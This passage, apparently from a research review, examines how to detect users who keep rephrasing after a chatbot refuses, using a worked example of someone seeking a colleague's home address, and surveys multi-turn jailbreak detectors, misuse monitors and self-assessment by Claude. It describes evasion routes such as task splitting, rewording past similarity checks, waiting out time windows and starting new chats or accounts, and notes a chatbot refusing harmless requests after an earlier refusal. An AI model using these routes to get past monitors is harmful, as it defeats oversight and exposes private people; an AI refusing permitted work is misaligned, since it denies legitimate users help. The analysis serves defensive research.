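| Sameness of the information sought | Whether a full answer would disclose the withheld content | Someone who wants the address to send flowers | The address itself, unless he can get it in pieces |
| Narrowing | Requests that get steadily closer to the withheld detail | Ruth asks which county the person lives in so that she can choose a process server | A less natural order of questions |
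| Inconsistent purposes | Reasons that conflict with each other or with the requests | Someone who gives a vague reason first and the private one later | Keeping to one story, or giving none |
| Reaction to a safe alternative | Whether the user accepts help that meets the stated purpose without the withheld content | Ruth can't afford a process server | Pretending to accept |
| Timing | Short gaps between a refusal and the next request | An impatient user, or software that resends automatically | Waiting |

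Researchers have seldom tested these signals separately, so most of the last column is inferred from how each signal works. Published detectors tend to combine several signals. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* scores topic drift, disclosures and refusals. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look for 11 cues before it replies, including claims of authority, task splitting and a conversation that gradually narrows towards harmful content.

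### Three messages about Dana Reyes

Suppose Ruth and Carl are now looking for a different colleague, a woman named Dana Reyes. Each types "home address of my former colleague Dana Reyes", and the model refuses. Without the stop words "of" and "my", the request has six terms. The next table compares it with three follow-ups, using the overlap formula from the Bing study but counting only exact matches.

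| Follow-up | Terms in common | Overlap | Would a full answer disclose the address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl: "Current home address Dana Reyes" | home, address, Dana, Reyes | 4/7 = 0.57 | Yes |
| Carl: "Which street does she live on now" | none | 0 | Yes |
| Ruth: "Who can deliver court papers to Dana Reyes if I lack her address?" | Dana, Reyes, address | 3/10 = 0.30 | No |

As before, the street counts as a useful part of the address.

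No threshold on word overlap gets all three right. Carl's question about the street has an overlap of zero, so a threshold low enough to catch it would flag every message. A threshold of 0.5 wouldn't flag Ruth, but it would catch only the rewording that took Carl the least effort. Looser matching might link "street" to "address", but the detector would still have to work out that "she" means "Dana Reyes".

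Ruth scores higher than Carl's second attempt because she has to say whom she is talking about and what she lacks. Clarifications will often score higher than evasive rewordings, because a person explaining a misunderstanding usually mentions what the model misunderstood, while a person trying to avoid a filter has a reason not to.

Overlap is still useful for detecting people who retry without changing their words. Deshmukh and colleagues found that exact repeats were about twice as common after a refusal as after other replies, so some users do nothing to hide a retry. Checking for repeats also takes little compute, but a low overlap score shouldn't count in a user's favour.

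### Similar meaning and the same request

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. A detector can compare the embeddings $a$ and $b$ of two messages with cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they have nothing in common. This should help with Carl's question about the street, because living on a street has a lot to do with having a home address. Ruth's question is about addresses too, however, and the detector needs to know whether two messages ask for the same thing.

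Embeddings can miss small changes that reverse the meaning of a text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence stating that funding for grants may be available. Adding "very well" after "may" barely changes the meaning, and the new version had a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the original instead gave a similarity of 0.98, higher than that of the paraphrase.

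*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for a related fault with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. The Dana Reyes messages have the same structure, with the refused request as the original, the question about the street as a rough paraphrase, and Ruth's question as the distractor. Even embeddings trained to place similar meanings together failed when the distractor shared enough words with the original.

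A model seems to compare two texts better when it reads them together. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) used pairs of sentences matched for word overlap, so counting shared words would not help. Such pairs are hard because sentences with nearly the same words can mean different things, as in "Dana sued her landlord" and "Dana's landlord sued her." Methods that processed each sentence separately did worse than one that processed both together, even after training on 49,000 pairs. A detector would therefore do better to give a model the refused request and the new message together than to compare stored embeddings. This is slower, because the model has to read a new pair for every earlier refusal it checks.

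Attackers can also target the embeddings directly. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that grouping similar requests, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does, stopped attackers who only sent small variations but not those who adapted to the defence.

### Counts and gaps

Counting requests after a refusal requires first deciding which replies were refusals and which later messages asked for the same content.

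Automated judges don't always agree on whether a reply is a refusal. Kireyev used two models to label refusals, and they gave the same label to 89% of the replies both assessed. Simple keyword lists may do much worse. The list in *Stateful Guardrails* agreed with Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, on only 11.5% of 200 test turns. Some disagreement is expected, because Llama Guard classifies content as safe or unsafe and isn't designed to recognise refusals.

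The Dana Reyes messages show how much the second decision matters. If the detector counts every follow-up with a word overlap of at least 0.25, Carl's two messages add one to his count and Ruth's single message adds one to hers. If it counts messages for which a full answer would disclose the address, Carl has two and Ruth has none. Both counts are simple sums, so a count is robust to rewording only if the test for including a message is also robust.

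With a good test for retries, the retry count is one of the few signals that are hard to hide. A user who stops after one retry to keep the count low gives up other early attempts that would have raised their chance of success. The user's other option is to spread the attempts over new conversations or accounts.

*Stateful Guardrails* also measures whether refusals become less frequent as a conversation goes on. This could reveal a model gradually starting to comply, but the default setting needs six replies to calculate a trend, and the user may already have the refused content by then.

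The count should also start only after a refusal, because people send long runs of similar requests for other reasons. Deshmukh and colleagues traced families of story prompts in WildChat and found that half had three prompts or fewer, but the largest had 1,811. Among users who wrote both explicit stories and other kinds, the explicit families were about 1.5 times as large as the others, even when the model had refused none of the prompts. These users seem to have kept going because they were interested in the results.

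Timing is much easier to change. Hassan and colleagues gave their classifier the shortest, longest and average gap between queries, and interpreted the short gaps in the tax software session as impatience. A detector with the two-hour limit that Deshmukh and colleagues used for repeated prompts would miss Carl if he went out for the afternoon between attempts. Waiting is a greater burden for an automated attack, but a program that needs twenty attempts and pauses for two hours between them would still finish in about a day and a half.

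### Narrowing, stories and alternatives

Carl might ask which city Dana Reyes lives in, then which neighbourhood, then which street. Each question brings him closer to the withheld detail. *TRACE* calls this pattern gradual escalation. But useful help can also require increasingly specific questions. Ruth may need to know the county to choose a process server, and she may have to name a town before anyone will quote a price. Her questions stop short of the address, but a detector can't identify that stopping point in advance. Carl can also break the pattern by asking about the street first or interspersing unrelated questions.

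Inconsistent purposes were good evidence in the logs from attackers' machines, where one user's story about a home network was inconsistent with the nearly 2,000 Android televisions involved. But a change of story can have an innocent explanation. Ruth might first write that she needs to get in touch with Dana Reyes and mention the lawsuit only after a refusal, because she would rather keep it private. Both statements are true, and the second is more specific. A story conflicts with a request when it makes the request unnecessary. For instance, if Carl were Dana's housemate, as he claims, he would already have her address.

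Carl can easily hide this signal because he needs only one plausible story, which he can take from Ruth. The signal will therefore mostly catch people who improvise.

Models are also poor at identifying the techniques people use to jailbreak other models. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), GPT-5 tried to identify these techniques in conversations with the final reply removed. It found 22% of them when they were sorted into broad categories, and 26% when it also had a list of known techniques. The study didn't test for contradictory stories, which may be easier to recognise, but its results are discouraging for any detector that depends on identifying the user's techniques.

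Miah and colleagues try to prevent a model from settling too early on one view of the user. Their model writes the strongest case that the user is harmless and the strongest case that the user is manipulating it, then rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. This method suits ambiguous evidence, such as a changed story, but Ruth and Carl will still get the same two ratings if they have written the same messages.

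They may still react differently to a safe alternative such as a process server. The alternative must serve the user's stated purpose, because rejecting irrelevant help reveals nothing about the user.

This is a hypothesis, since no published study appears to have tested whether harmless users accept such offers more often than people who are probing. The closest evidence is the context switching in the simulations by Zheng and colleagues, but those users followed a script and were all harmless, so the results can't show how anyone would respond to an offer. A proper test would make the same offer to refused users whose purposes the researchers already knew, some harmless and some not, and record what each did next.

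Carl could also say "thanks, that's perfect" and ask for the address again ten minutes later. Pretending to be satisfied delays him but doesn't get him the address, so he eventually has to ask again. A detector therefore shouldn't erase its record when a user accepts an alternative.

### What an attacker has to keep constant

Most of these signals concern things that Carl can change without giving up what he wants. The argument for relying on the content sought instead has three steps:

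1. Carl succeeds only if the model discloses the address, or enough to find it.
2. The model could disclose it in response to many different wordings, stories, orders and speeds.
3. Whatever Carl varies, his requests must together call for an answer that discloses the address.

Signals based on the wording, story, order or speed of requests can disappear while an attacker is still on course to get the information they want. A signal based on what information they seek disappears only if they stop seeking it or the detector makes a mistake, so we should expect it to last longest if attackers adapt.

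Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, make a similar distinction between a prompt's goal, which is the task it sets, and its framing, which is how it presents that task. In their simplified account of a model's decision, the goal $G$ fixes the benefits $r$ and penalties $b$ of complying, and the framing $F$ fixes the weights $\omega$ that the model gives them. The model complies if

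$$\omega(F)\cdot(r-b)>U,$$

where $U$ is a threshold.

Suppose that disclosing the address scores +3 for usefulness and −4 for Dana's privacy, and that $U$ is 0. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the total is $1.5-2=-0.5$, so the model refuses. If a story about court papers changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, the total becomes $2.1-1.2=0.9$, and the model complies. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a new framing could change the decision without changing the address or the harm of disclosing it.

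*TRACE* applies a similar principle to choosing a response. It rates requests from 1 to 5, where 4 is a disguised harmful request and 5 is an overtly harmful one. The model declines both.

However, Farzam and colleagues built a detector based on a request's framing rather than its goal. They reasoned that jailbreaks present a task differently from ordinary requests, whatever the task is. The version that used the most informative layer of each model was right 74% to 94% of the time across eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier method. This supports using signals based on form, at least against attackers who haven't adapted to them. The test didn't include attempts to make a harmful request look ordinary, because GPT-4.1 wrote the new framings in the style of existing jailbreaks. A framing detector would also have to treat Ruth's story and Carl's copy of it the same way.

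It may also be hard to separate a request's goal from its framing. The researchers trained a small network to divide a model's internal activity into one part for the goal and another for the framing. In Llama-3-8B, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal part, but the framing accounted for 18%. A detector that used only the goal part would therefore still respond somewhat to changes in framing.

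### Splitting, mistaken judges and shared needs

Task splitting is the most serious problem for the argument, because a user can seek the address without asking for it in any single message. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that each answer may be allowed on its own, since the harm appears only when someone combines them. A detector that checks each message separately would flag none of them.

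It could instead ask whether the answers so far, together with the next one, would disclose the address. Suppose Carl knows that Dana lives in a city with 200,000 homes. We can measure what he still needs in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. To get to a single home, he needs

$$\log_2 200{,}000\approx 17.6\text{ bits}.$$

Learning that she lives in a neighbourhood of 5,000 homes gives Carl 5.3 bits, learning which street of 80 homes gives him another 6.0, and learning the house number gives him the remaining 6.3. He can divide the questions differently or change their order, but he still needs the same total. If he already knows the neighbourhood or finds the street on social media, though, he needs less from the chatbot, and the detector will count only part of the total.

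*Stateful Guardrails* describes a system that tracks which attributes the model has disclosed about each person mentioned, from a list such as name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. The system gives more weight to more sensitive attributes. In the paper's illustrations, it also squares the share disclosed, so a nearly complete profile scores much higher than a few facts. Two attributes out of six give $(2/6)^2\approx0.11$, while five out of six give $(5/6)^2\approx0.69$.

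The system did badly on the conversations most like Carl's. One part of its test included conversations that pieced together facts about invented people and harmless ones about historical figures such as Marie Curie. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. The combined score for drift, disclosures and refusals had an AUROC of only 0.16.

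The paper attributes this to the disclosure score, because conversations about historical figures contain many names and places for the software to count. But drift appears to be the larger problem, since removing the drift score improved the paper's combined result to 0.68, while removing the disclosure score reduced it to zero. A user who collects facts about one person has little reason to change the subject, so a detector that treats drift as suspicious may rank such a user as safer than an ordinary one. Tracking disclosures may still be the right idea for Carl's case, but 0.68 is far from reliable.

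A judge can also make mistakes about a single message. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, on paraphrases that kept the meaning. Rewording changed 36% to 75% of confident unsafe verdicts, depending on the model, but under 1% of confident safe ones. Several of the high figures are round numbers such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that the models confidently rated few texts unsafe. Even so, the error rate was higher in the direction that would help Carl, from unsafe to safe.

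Those models were judging whether a text was harmful. "Would a full answer include Dana's address?" is a narrower question and may be easier to answer consistently, but that needs testing. A detector that relies on a model's stated answer may also miss a match that is detectable in the model's internal activity. In *Computation Over Geometry*, a probe of the internal activity of Llama 3 and Mistral scored 0.90 at recognising whether two sentences meant the same, while the models' stated answers scored 0.61. The user also writes part of what the judging model reads, and may word it to mislead the model.

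Even a perfect judge would flag some harmless people. Dana's cousin may want the address to send flowers, and may ask three times because the refusal seems absurd. The judge is right to answer "yes" each time, since all three requests seek the withheld content, but the signal doesn't show why the cousin wants it. For some subjects, such as the maximum dose of a medicine, most people who persist might be harmless.

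### Tests with reworded messages

*Stateful Guardrails* compares different signals under paraphrase most directly. Its original test used 1,200 artificial conversations with eight user messages each, half of them harmful and half harmless on matching topics. A program assembled the conversations from 75 templates, so a detector might have learned the templates' phrases instead of anything about attacks. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of every template, built a new set of conversations from the paraphrases, and retrained and retested the detectors. The table shows the AUROC on 240 conversations that the detectors hadn't trained on.

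| Detector | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Topic drift alone | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Drift, disclosures and refusals with fixed weights | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| CRA-Net, a small network trained on these and other features | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| CRA-Net DA, trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole conversation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rewording hardly affected the first two detectors, but they were not much better than guessing even before it. CRA-Net lost much of its advantage, which suggests that it had depended on the original phrases. On paraphrased task splitting it scored 0.42, worse than chance. CRA-Net DA was stable overall and scored 0.74 on task splitting. Another version of CRA-Net improved from 0.88 to 0.93, so more varied wording didn't hurt every trained detector.

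GPT-4o-mini, which read the whole conversation, made no ranking errors on either set, as expected from the argument about content. But it could use every signal in the conversation, so the result doesn't establish why it did so well. It had also written the paraphrases it judged. The other detectors were trained on the new wording, so their scores don't show how well they would perform on wording they had never encountered. The paraphrases were also ordinary rewrites, not ones chosen to avoid detection.

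*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a test of prompts reworded to evade a defence's first check. That check compares a prompt with stored examples of known attacks, and an AI agent then makes a second check. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until each prompt's similarity to known attacks fell below the defence's threshold.

| Prompts | Passed the agent's check | Succeeded |
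|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Reworded to lower similarity | 3.3% | 1.4% |

Lowering the similarity score didn't help the attacker overall. The paper suggests that the rewriting may have removed some of what made the jailbreaks work. If so, attackers can't always change the wording without weakening the prompt, and the second step of the argument above overestimates those who depend on a carefully written one. That step probably holds better for Carl, who has a plain question and can ask it many times in plain words.

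However, the rewriting targeted only the similarity score, and an attacker who knew about the agent would try to evade both checks. The test also used separate prompts, so it can't show whether a detector would recognise one user's fifth attempt to get the same address.

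## Detectors that read the whole conversation

No single session-level signal reliably separates a harmless user who rephrases a refused request from someone trying to extract the refused content, so most detectors combine several signals or use a model trained to find evidence in the whole conversation. Researchers then measure false alarms on a collection of harmless conversations, and the choice of collection can matter as much as the detector's design. If those conversations are about recipes and homework, a detector can score well simply because attacks look different from ordinary chat, but it might still flag harmless users who raise a sensitive subject, get a refusal and try again. A low false-positive rate is reassuring only if the collection includes such users.

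### Running risk scores

One way to combine signals is to turn each into a number, add them up after every reply, and issue a warning when the total passes a threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* calls its version Conversational Risk Accumulation. With the default weights, the score after turn $t$ is

$$R_t = 0.35\,D_t + 0.45\,I_t + 0.20\,G_t.$$

Each of the three parts lies between 0 and 1:

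- Drift is $D_t=(1-\cos(e_0,e_t))/2$. It compares an embedding of the user's stated purpose at the start, $e_0$, with an embedding of a summary of the conversation so far, $e_t$.
- Information is $I_t=\sum_k w_k a_k^2\,/\sum_k w_k^{\max}$. For each person or organisation $k$, $a_k$ is the share of attributes that the model has disclosed, $w_k$ is their total sensitivity, and $w_k^{\max}$ is what that total would be if the model had disclosed everything.
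- Compliance is $G_t=1/(1+e^{\kappa b_t})$. The software marks each recent reply 1 if it is a refusal and 0 if not, then fits a straight line with slope $b_t$ through the marks. The setting $\kappa$ controls how strongly the slope counts. $G_t$ is above 0.5 when refusals are becoming rarer.

Suppose the model refuses Carl's first two questions about Dana Reyes and answers the next four, by which time it has disclosed five of six equally sensitive attributes. The marks 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 have a slope of −0.23, so with $\kappa=1$ the compliance part is 0.56. The information part is $\tfrac56\times(\tfrac56)^2=0.58$. Carl has stayed on the subject, so let drift be 0.10. The total is

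$$0.35(0.10)+0.45(0.58)+0.20(0.56)\approx0.41.$$

The default warning level is 0.45, so the combined score triggers no warning until the model discloses the last attribute. The framework also has a separate warning level of 0.20 for the information part of the score, and Carl would have passed that level with the fourth attribute.

If Ruth's clarification works, the model goes from refusing to helping, and the compliance part raises her score just as it raises Carl's. This signal can separate them only if harmless users never persuade a model to help after it refuses, which seems to have been true in the paper's benchmark. In one group of attacks, users wore down a model's refusals. The weighted sum ranked every one of these attacks above every harmless conversation on the same topics, which would be surprising if the harmless users had also started with refusals and ended with help.

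Across the whole benchmark, the weighted sum was barely better than guessing. With its threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged 67% of harmless conversations. The paper keeps it only as a diagnostic tool and instead recommends CRA-Net, a small neural network that uses the three parts along with five other features, such as the length of each reply and the number of newly mentioned names, and updates its estimate after every turn. When also set to catch 90% of attacks, CRA-Net flagged 0.8% of harmless conversations in the original wording but 43% in the paraphrased version. CRA-Net DA, the version trained to ignore the type of attack, flagged 29% in the original wording and 18% in the paraphrased version.

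CRA-Net also did badly on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers trained it on two of the three types and tested it on the third, its AUROC was 0.45 for task splitting and 0.00 for conversations that pieced together facts about a person, meaning every harmless conversation scored higher than every attack of that second type.

The paper includes two checks on conversations with real users, but none on a company's own logs. In the first, the researchers took 1,000 harmless chats from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that people chose to share. With thresholds that caught 90% of attacks on a larger benchmark, CRA-Net flagged 80% of these chats and CRA-Net DA flagged all of them. The researchers then chose new thresholds to suit the chats. Raising CRA-Net DA's threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 reduced its false-positive rate from 100% to zero, so all 1,000 chats had scored between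 those two values. Because the researchers set the new threshold using these same chats, the zero rate is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on new ones.

The paper also reports that CRA-Net DA caught 100% of attacks at the higher threshold but 90% at the lower one. These figures can't both come from the same conversations, because raising a threshold can't make a detector flag more attacks. The researchers also filtered the ShareGPT chats for unsafe keywords, which probably removed many of the people most likely to have been refused.

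The second check used 750 attacks from human testers and 222 harmless ShareGPT chats, each with three user messages. Matching the lengths was important because every attack in the attacks' original collection had three user messages and every harmless conversation had one. A program that only counted messages would have scored perfectly on that collection.

CRA-Net's AUROC on this check was 0.92, but at the threshold the researchers set in advance, it caught only 21% of attacks while flagging 1.8% of harmless chats. Two existing guard models scored the same conversations without training on the benchmark. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.997, while Llama Guard 3 had 0.70, down from 0.996 on the artificial conversations.

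### A trained classifier

Hu and colleagues leave their classifier to learn its own signals from labelled conversations. It works in two stages:

1. A language model reads each message separately and produces a numerical summary of it, along with a representation of each token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. A smaller network compares the summaries in order, taking account of who wrote each message. It can also look back at individual tokens before it estimates the probability of a jailbreak.

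This design takes much less computing than comparing every token with every other, which would require about 38 million comparisons in every layer for a conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each. However, the classifier keeps only the latest 24 messages, including the chatbot's, so Carl could push a refusal out of that window with a dozen harmless exchanges.

The researchers tested it on 14,038 conversations, 8,182 of them harmless. They measured precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that were attacks, and F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

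| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage classifier | 92.1% | 95.9% | 0.94 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 0.87 | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 0.77 | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, three analyses, any one raises an alarm | 47.1% | 85.3% | 0.61 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns only | 36.2% | 88.5% | 0.51 | 3.4% |

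The classifier therefore flagged about 230 harmless conversations and missed about 465 attacks. It outperformed the Claude models partly because it had trained on 98,626 labelled conversations, many from the same kinds of source as the test, while the Claude models presumably had only instructions.

Comparing messages with one another improved detection. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second stage with a simple average of the summaries, recall fell to 75.6%. When they kept the comparison of summaries but removed the ability to look back at tokens, the false-positive rate rose to 5.1%. They explain that the detector flagged harmless instructional conversations because a lesson that becomes steadily more advanced follows the same overall pattern as an escalating attack.

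Most of the harmless conversations came from public collections, including WildChat, ShareGPT and UltraChat. The researchers added some on sensitive topics and generated others, called "hard negatives", to resemble attacks. They describe the hard negatives as having features such as increasing complexity, changes of topic and unusual length.

Hu and colleagues don't list a retry after a refusal among their features, but their training set included 4,657 examples of what they call refusal persistence, in which an attacker keeps rephrasing a refused request until the model complies. The classifier could easily learn from these that rewording after a refusal means an attack. The public chats would provide few counterexamples because they contain so few refusals.

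The overall false-positive rate could hide this mistake. If 100 of the 8,182 harmless conversations involved someone like Ruth, the classifier could flag all 100, along with 130 others, and its false-positive rate would still be 2.8%.

### Weighing two explanations before replying

The detectors above produce a number that someone has to act on. In TRACE, Miah and colleagues instead train the chatbot itself to assess the conversation before each reply. The chatbot weighs a harmless reading of the conversation against an adversarial one, then gives it a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at scores of 1 or 2, answers with caution at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

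The middle option suits Ruth because a chatbot that isn't sure whether to believe her can still suggest a process server, without either trusting her completely or ending the discussion.

The training data came from 4,000 conversations produced by five automated attack methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations, and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example assessments, and a small Llama model learned to imitate them. A second stage of training rewarded the Llama model according to how close its risk score was to Claude's.

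| Llama's score compared with Claude's | Reward |
|---|---|
| The same | +1.0 |
| One point too high | −0.2 |
| One point too low | −0.4 |
| Two or more points off | −1.0 |

Underestimating a risk by one point is therefore worse than overestimating it by one point. Even a one-point error can change how the chatbot responds, although the paper describes two-point errors as the ones that do. If Ruth's request deserves a 2 and the model gives it a 3, she gets a guarded answer instead of a full one.

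Miah and colleagues tested the system with 120 harmful aims and seven automated attack methods, two of which weren't in the training data. On average, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time, compared with 31.4% for the best other defence and 74.9% for the same model with no defence. An attack succeeded if the chatbot gave harmful help, so a model that refuses too much could also have a low success rate. To check for this, they tested harmless requests that sound harmful, and the model complied with 93.3% of them. The remaining 6.7% is the closest result to a false-positive rate, but it counts unhelpful replies, not false alarms about a user.

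The 600 sensitive conversations are a better harmless set than ordinary chat. The researchers started with requests that sound harmful but that a model ought to answer, some of them from the over-refusal collection OR-Bench, and had a language model write up to three earlier exchanges leading towards each one. This gives the chatbot examples of users approaching a sensitive subject for a good reason. However, the conversations build up to a first sensitive request and aren't designed to show a user recovering from a refusal. One sign of manipulation the model looks for is a user drawing on its earlier replies to keep pushing after a refusal. A misunderstood user may do the same, and without examples of this the model has little basis for telling the two apart.

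### Self-assessment by the deployed model

Anthropic has a model assess conversations too, but after it replies. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how this works:

1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

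The method takes little extra computing because Claude has just processed the conversation, and the system still holds the intermediate results in memory. A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the extra computing at under 2%. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

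The note about refusals would be especially useful for detecting persistent probing, because the model that wrote the reply also labels it.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the stronger model had marked as high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%. All three figures measure agreement with the stronger model, not accuracy. Suppose the stronger model flags 100 conversations, but 20 of them are with harmless people. Self-assessment could reach 78% by catching 78 of the 80 real cases and clearing all 20 harmless people. It could also reach 78% by catching only 58 real cases and repeating all 20 mistakes, which would be a much worse result.

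This also affects the false-positive rate, because if both models mistake Ruth for an attacker, the test counts that as a correct detection. Even if the test data included users who kept asking after a refusal, it wouldn't reveal the error unless someone checked the stronger model's verdicts.

The two models may well share some mistakes. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned self-assessment from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then from rewards that partly depended on matching its priority scores. 凤凰网 notes that Claude will miss whatever its teacher can't recognise. It also describes a test on four sizes of model, in which the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Larger models are evidently better at reproducing the expected verdicts, but if the teacher misjudges persistent users, they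 may also copy those mistakes more faithfully.

Some evidence suggests that Claude learned more than a list of prohibited subjects. 凤凰网 reports that when the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the model caught nearly as many of those cases as before. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This is good evidence that the method finds real abuse, but it doesn't show how many harmless people the method flags.

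O'Shei (2026), a software teacher, raises a different objection in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. If an attacker has just persuaded Claude to cooperate, the same model then has to judge whether it should have. A separate classifier might understand less, but the attacker hasn't been talking to it. In the Tubely case from the Talos logs, for example, the model might have repeated its innocent explanation of the files if asked to assess the conversation right afterwards. But a model may consider safety more carefully when asked about it directly than when trying to help. A useful test would compare self-assessment with a separate reviewer only on conversations in which the user had changed the model's mind.

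Self-assessment was much less effective at blocking attacks as they happened. 凤凰网 reports that blocking flagged conversations reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker knows which message triggered the block and can keep rewording. Anthropic therefore uses the assessments in the background and has its staff review accounts with repeated serious flags. This gives Carl less to learn from, but he may already have the address by the time anyone reviews his account.

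### Real chats as the harmless set

The effect of the harmless conversations is clearest when the detector and the attacks stay the same, as in Sheta and colleagues' comparison using GradSafe, a method designed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and computes a gradient, which describes how the model's internal settings would have to change to make that reply more likely. In a model trained to refuse harmful requests, such requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. GradSafe therefore scores the text by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient for known harmful prompts.

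To apply this to conversations, the researchers scored each run of up to three consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They used 537 attacks written by people and two sets of harmless conversations. One had 183 conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro on topics such as cooking and travel. The other had 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, chosen to match the attacks in length. The researchers set the threshold using the artificial conversations and applied it unchanged to the real ones.

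| Harmless conversations | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Gemini | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| Real, from WildChat | 0.76 | 90.9% |

A company that relied on the first row would think its detector was excellent, but would flag nine out of ten ordinary users. Some of the difference comes from conversation length rather than realism. The artificial conversations were shorter, mostly with two messages, and keeping the highest score gives a longer conversation more chances to set off an alarm.

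The researchers also found jailbreak prompts in the WildChat sample and left them in, since real traffic contains them. Some of the flags counted as false alarms were therefore correct, although that is unlikely to explain a rate of 91%. The same problem could affect any study that treats WildChat as harmless, and a classifier trained on such labels may learn to overlook some attacks.

On the Llama model, GradSafe did worse as it read more of the conversation. Its AUROC was 0.81 for single messages, 0.76 for runs of three, and 0.74 for all the user's messages together. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one when GradSafe combines them in a single gradient. On a Qwen model the order was reversed, but no setting exceeded 0.59. With JDPI, by contrast, adding the earlier messages had cut false alarms by more than half. Whether more context helps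 therefore depends on how the detector uses it and, for GradSafe, on which model supplies the gradients.

Even the single-message version of GradSafe caught only 51% of the human-written attacks when it flagged 10% of the real chats. It did no better than guessing on the 149 successful conversations from the automated Crescendo method. With runs of three messages, its AUROC on those conversations fell to 0.31, which means it typically rated the attacks as safer than ordinary chat. GradSafe reads only the user's messages. A Crescendo user asks polite, formal questions until the model supplies the harmful content, whereas many WildChat users write about upsetting or sensitive things in blunter language.

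The researchers tried three ways of correcting for ordinary conversation, such as subtracting the part of the gradient that harmless chats tend to share. Each made the results worse. Removing what was typical of harmless chats also removed some of the evidence of an attack.

### Testing on refused users

WildChat must include some harmless people who tried again after a refusal, which makes it a better test than invented chats about cooking. But there are few of them, and Sheta and colleagues didn't score them separately. None of the false-positive rates reported for these detectors is specific to people who persisted after a refusal, so we don't know how often the detectors would flag Ruth.

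A fairer test would use only conversations in which the model refuses and the user tries again. The harmless half could resemble CarryOnBench, whose simulated users all have legitimate purposes and often explain them. The other half could resemble the refusal persistence conversations that Hu and colleagues used for training, with the same subjects and number of attempts as the harmless half. If the test simply combined the two collections, a detector could learn to recognise the software that wrote each one, so the same people or the same program would have to write both halves, starting from identical first requests.

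## Requests spread across conversations and accounts

If the model refuses to tell Carl where Dana Reyes lives, he can open a new chat and ask again. A detector that reads one conversation at a time has no record of the first refusal. Researchers who study search logs can decide afterwards where a session ended, but a detector for live traffic needs a rule in advance for which requests to group together. It could group them by conversation, by account, or across all users who ask for something similar.

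| Unit | What it catches | What it misses | What the company has to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Repeated or escalating requests within one chat | Anyone who starts a new chat | The transcript, while the chat is in use |
| Account | Attempts spread over one account's chats | Anyone who uses a second account | A long history of each account's requests, or a summary of it |
| Similar requests from all users | Attempts spread over several accounts | Requests that the system doesn't recognise as similar | A record covering every user, with excerpts from suspicious conversations |

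Grouping requests by account or by similarity, rather than by conversation, catches more repeated attempts but also mixes more people together. A conversation usually has one author, whereas everyone at a law firm may share an account and ask for addresses all day. A group of similar requests can come from several people, so the company might refuse one person because of what another wrote.

### Starting a new chat

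Starting a new chat can erase the effect of a refusal. In *The Violation State* (2026), one account triggered copyright refusals in more than 30 conversations with an image-generating chatbot. After such a refusal, the chatbot also refused harmless requests in the same conversation, such as one for a picture of a coffee cup. It accepted the same request in a new conversation, and the account received no warnings or extra scrutiny. The company may have had account checks that worked too slowly to show up in the study.

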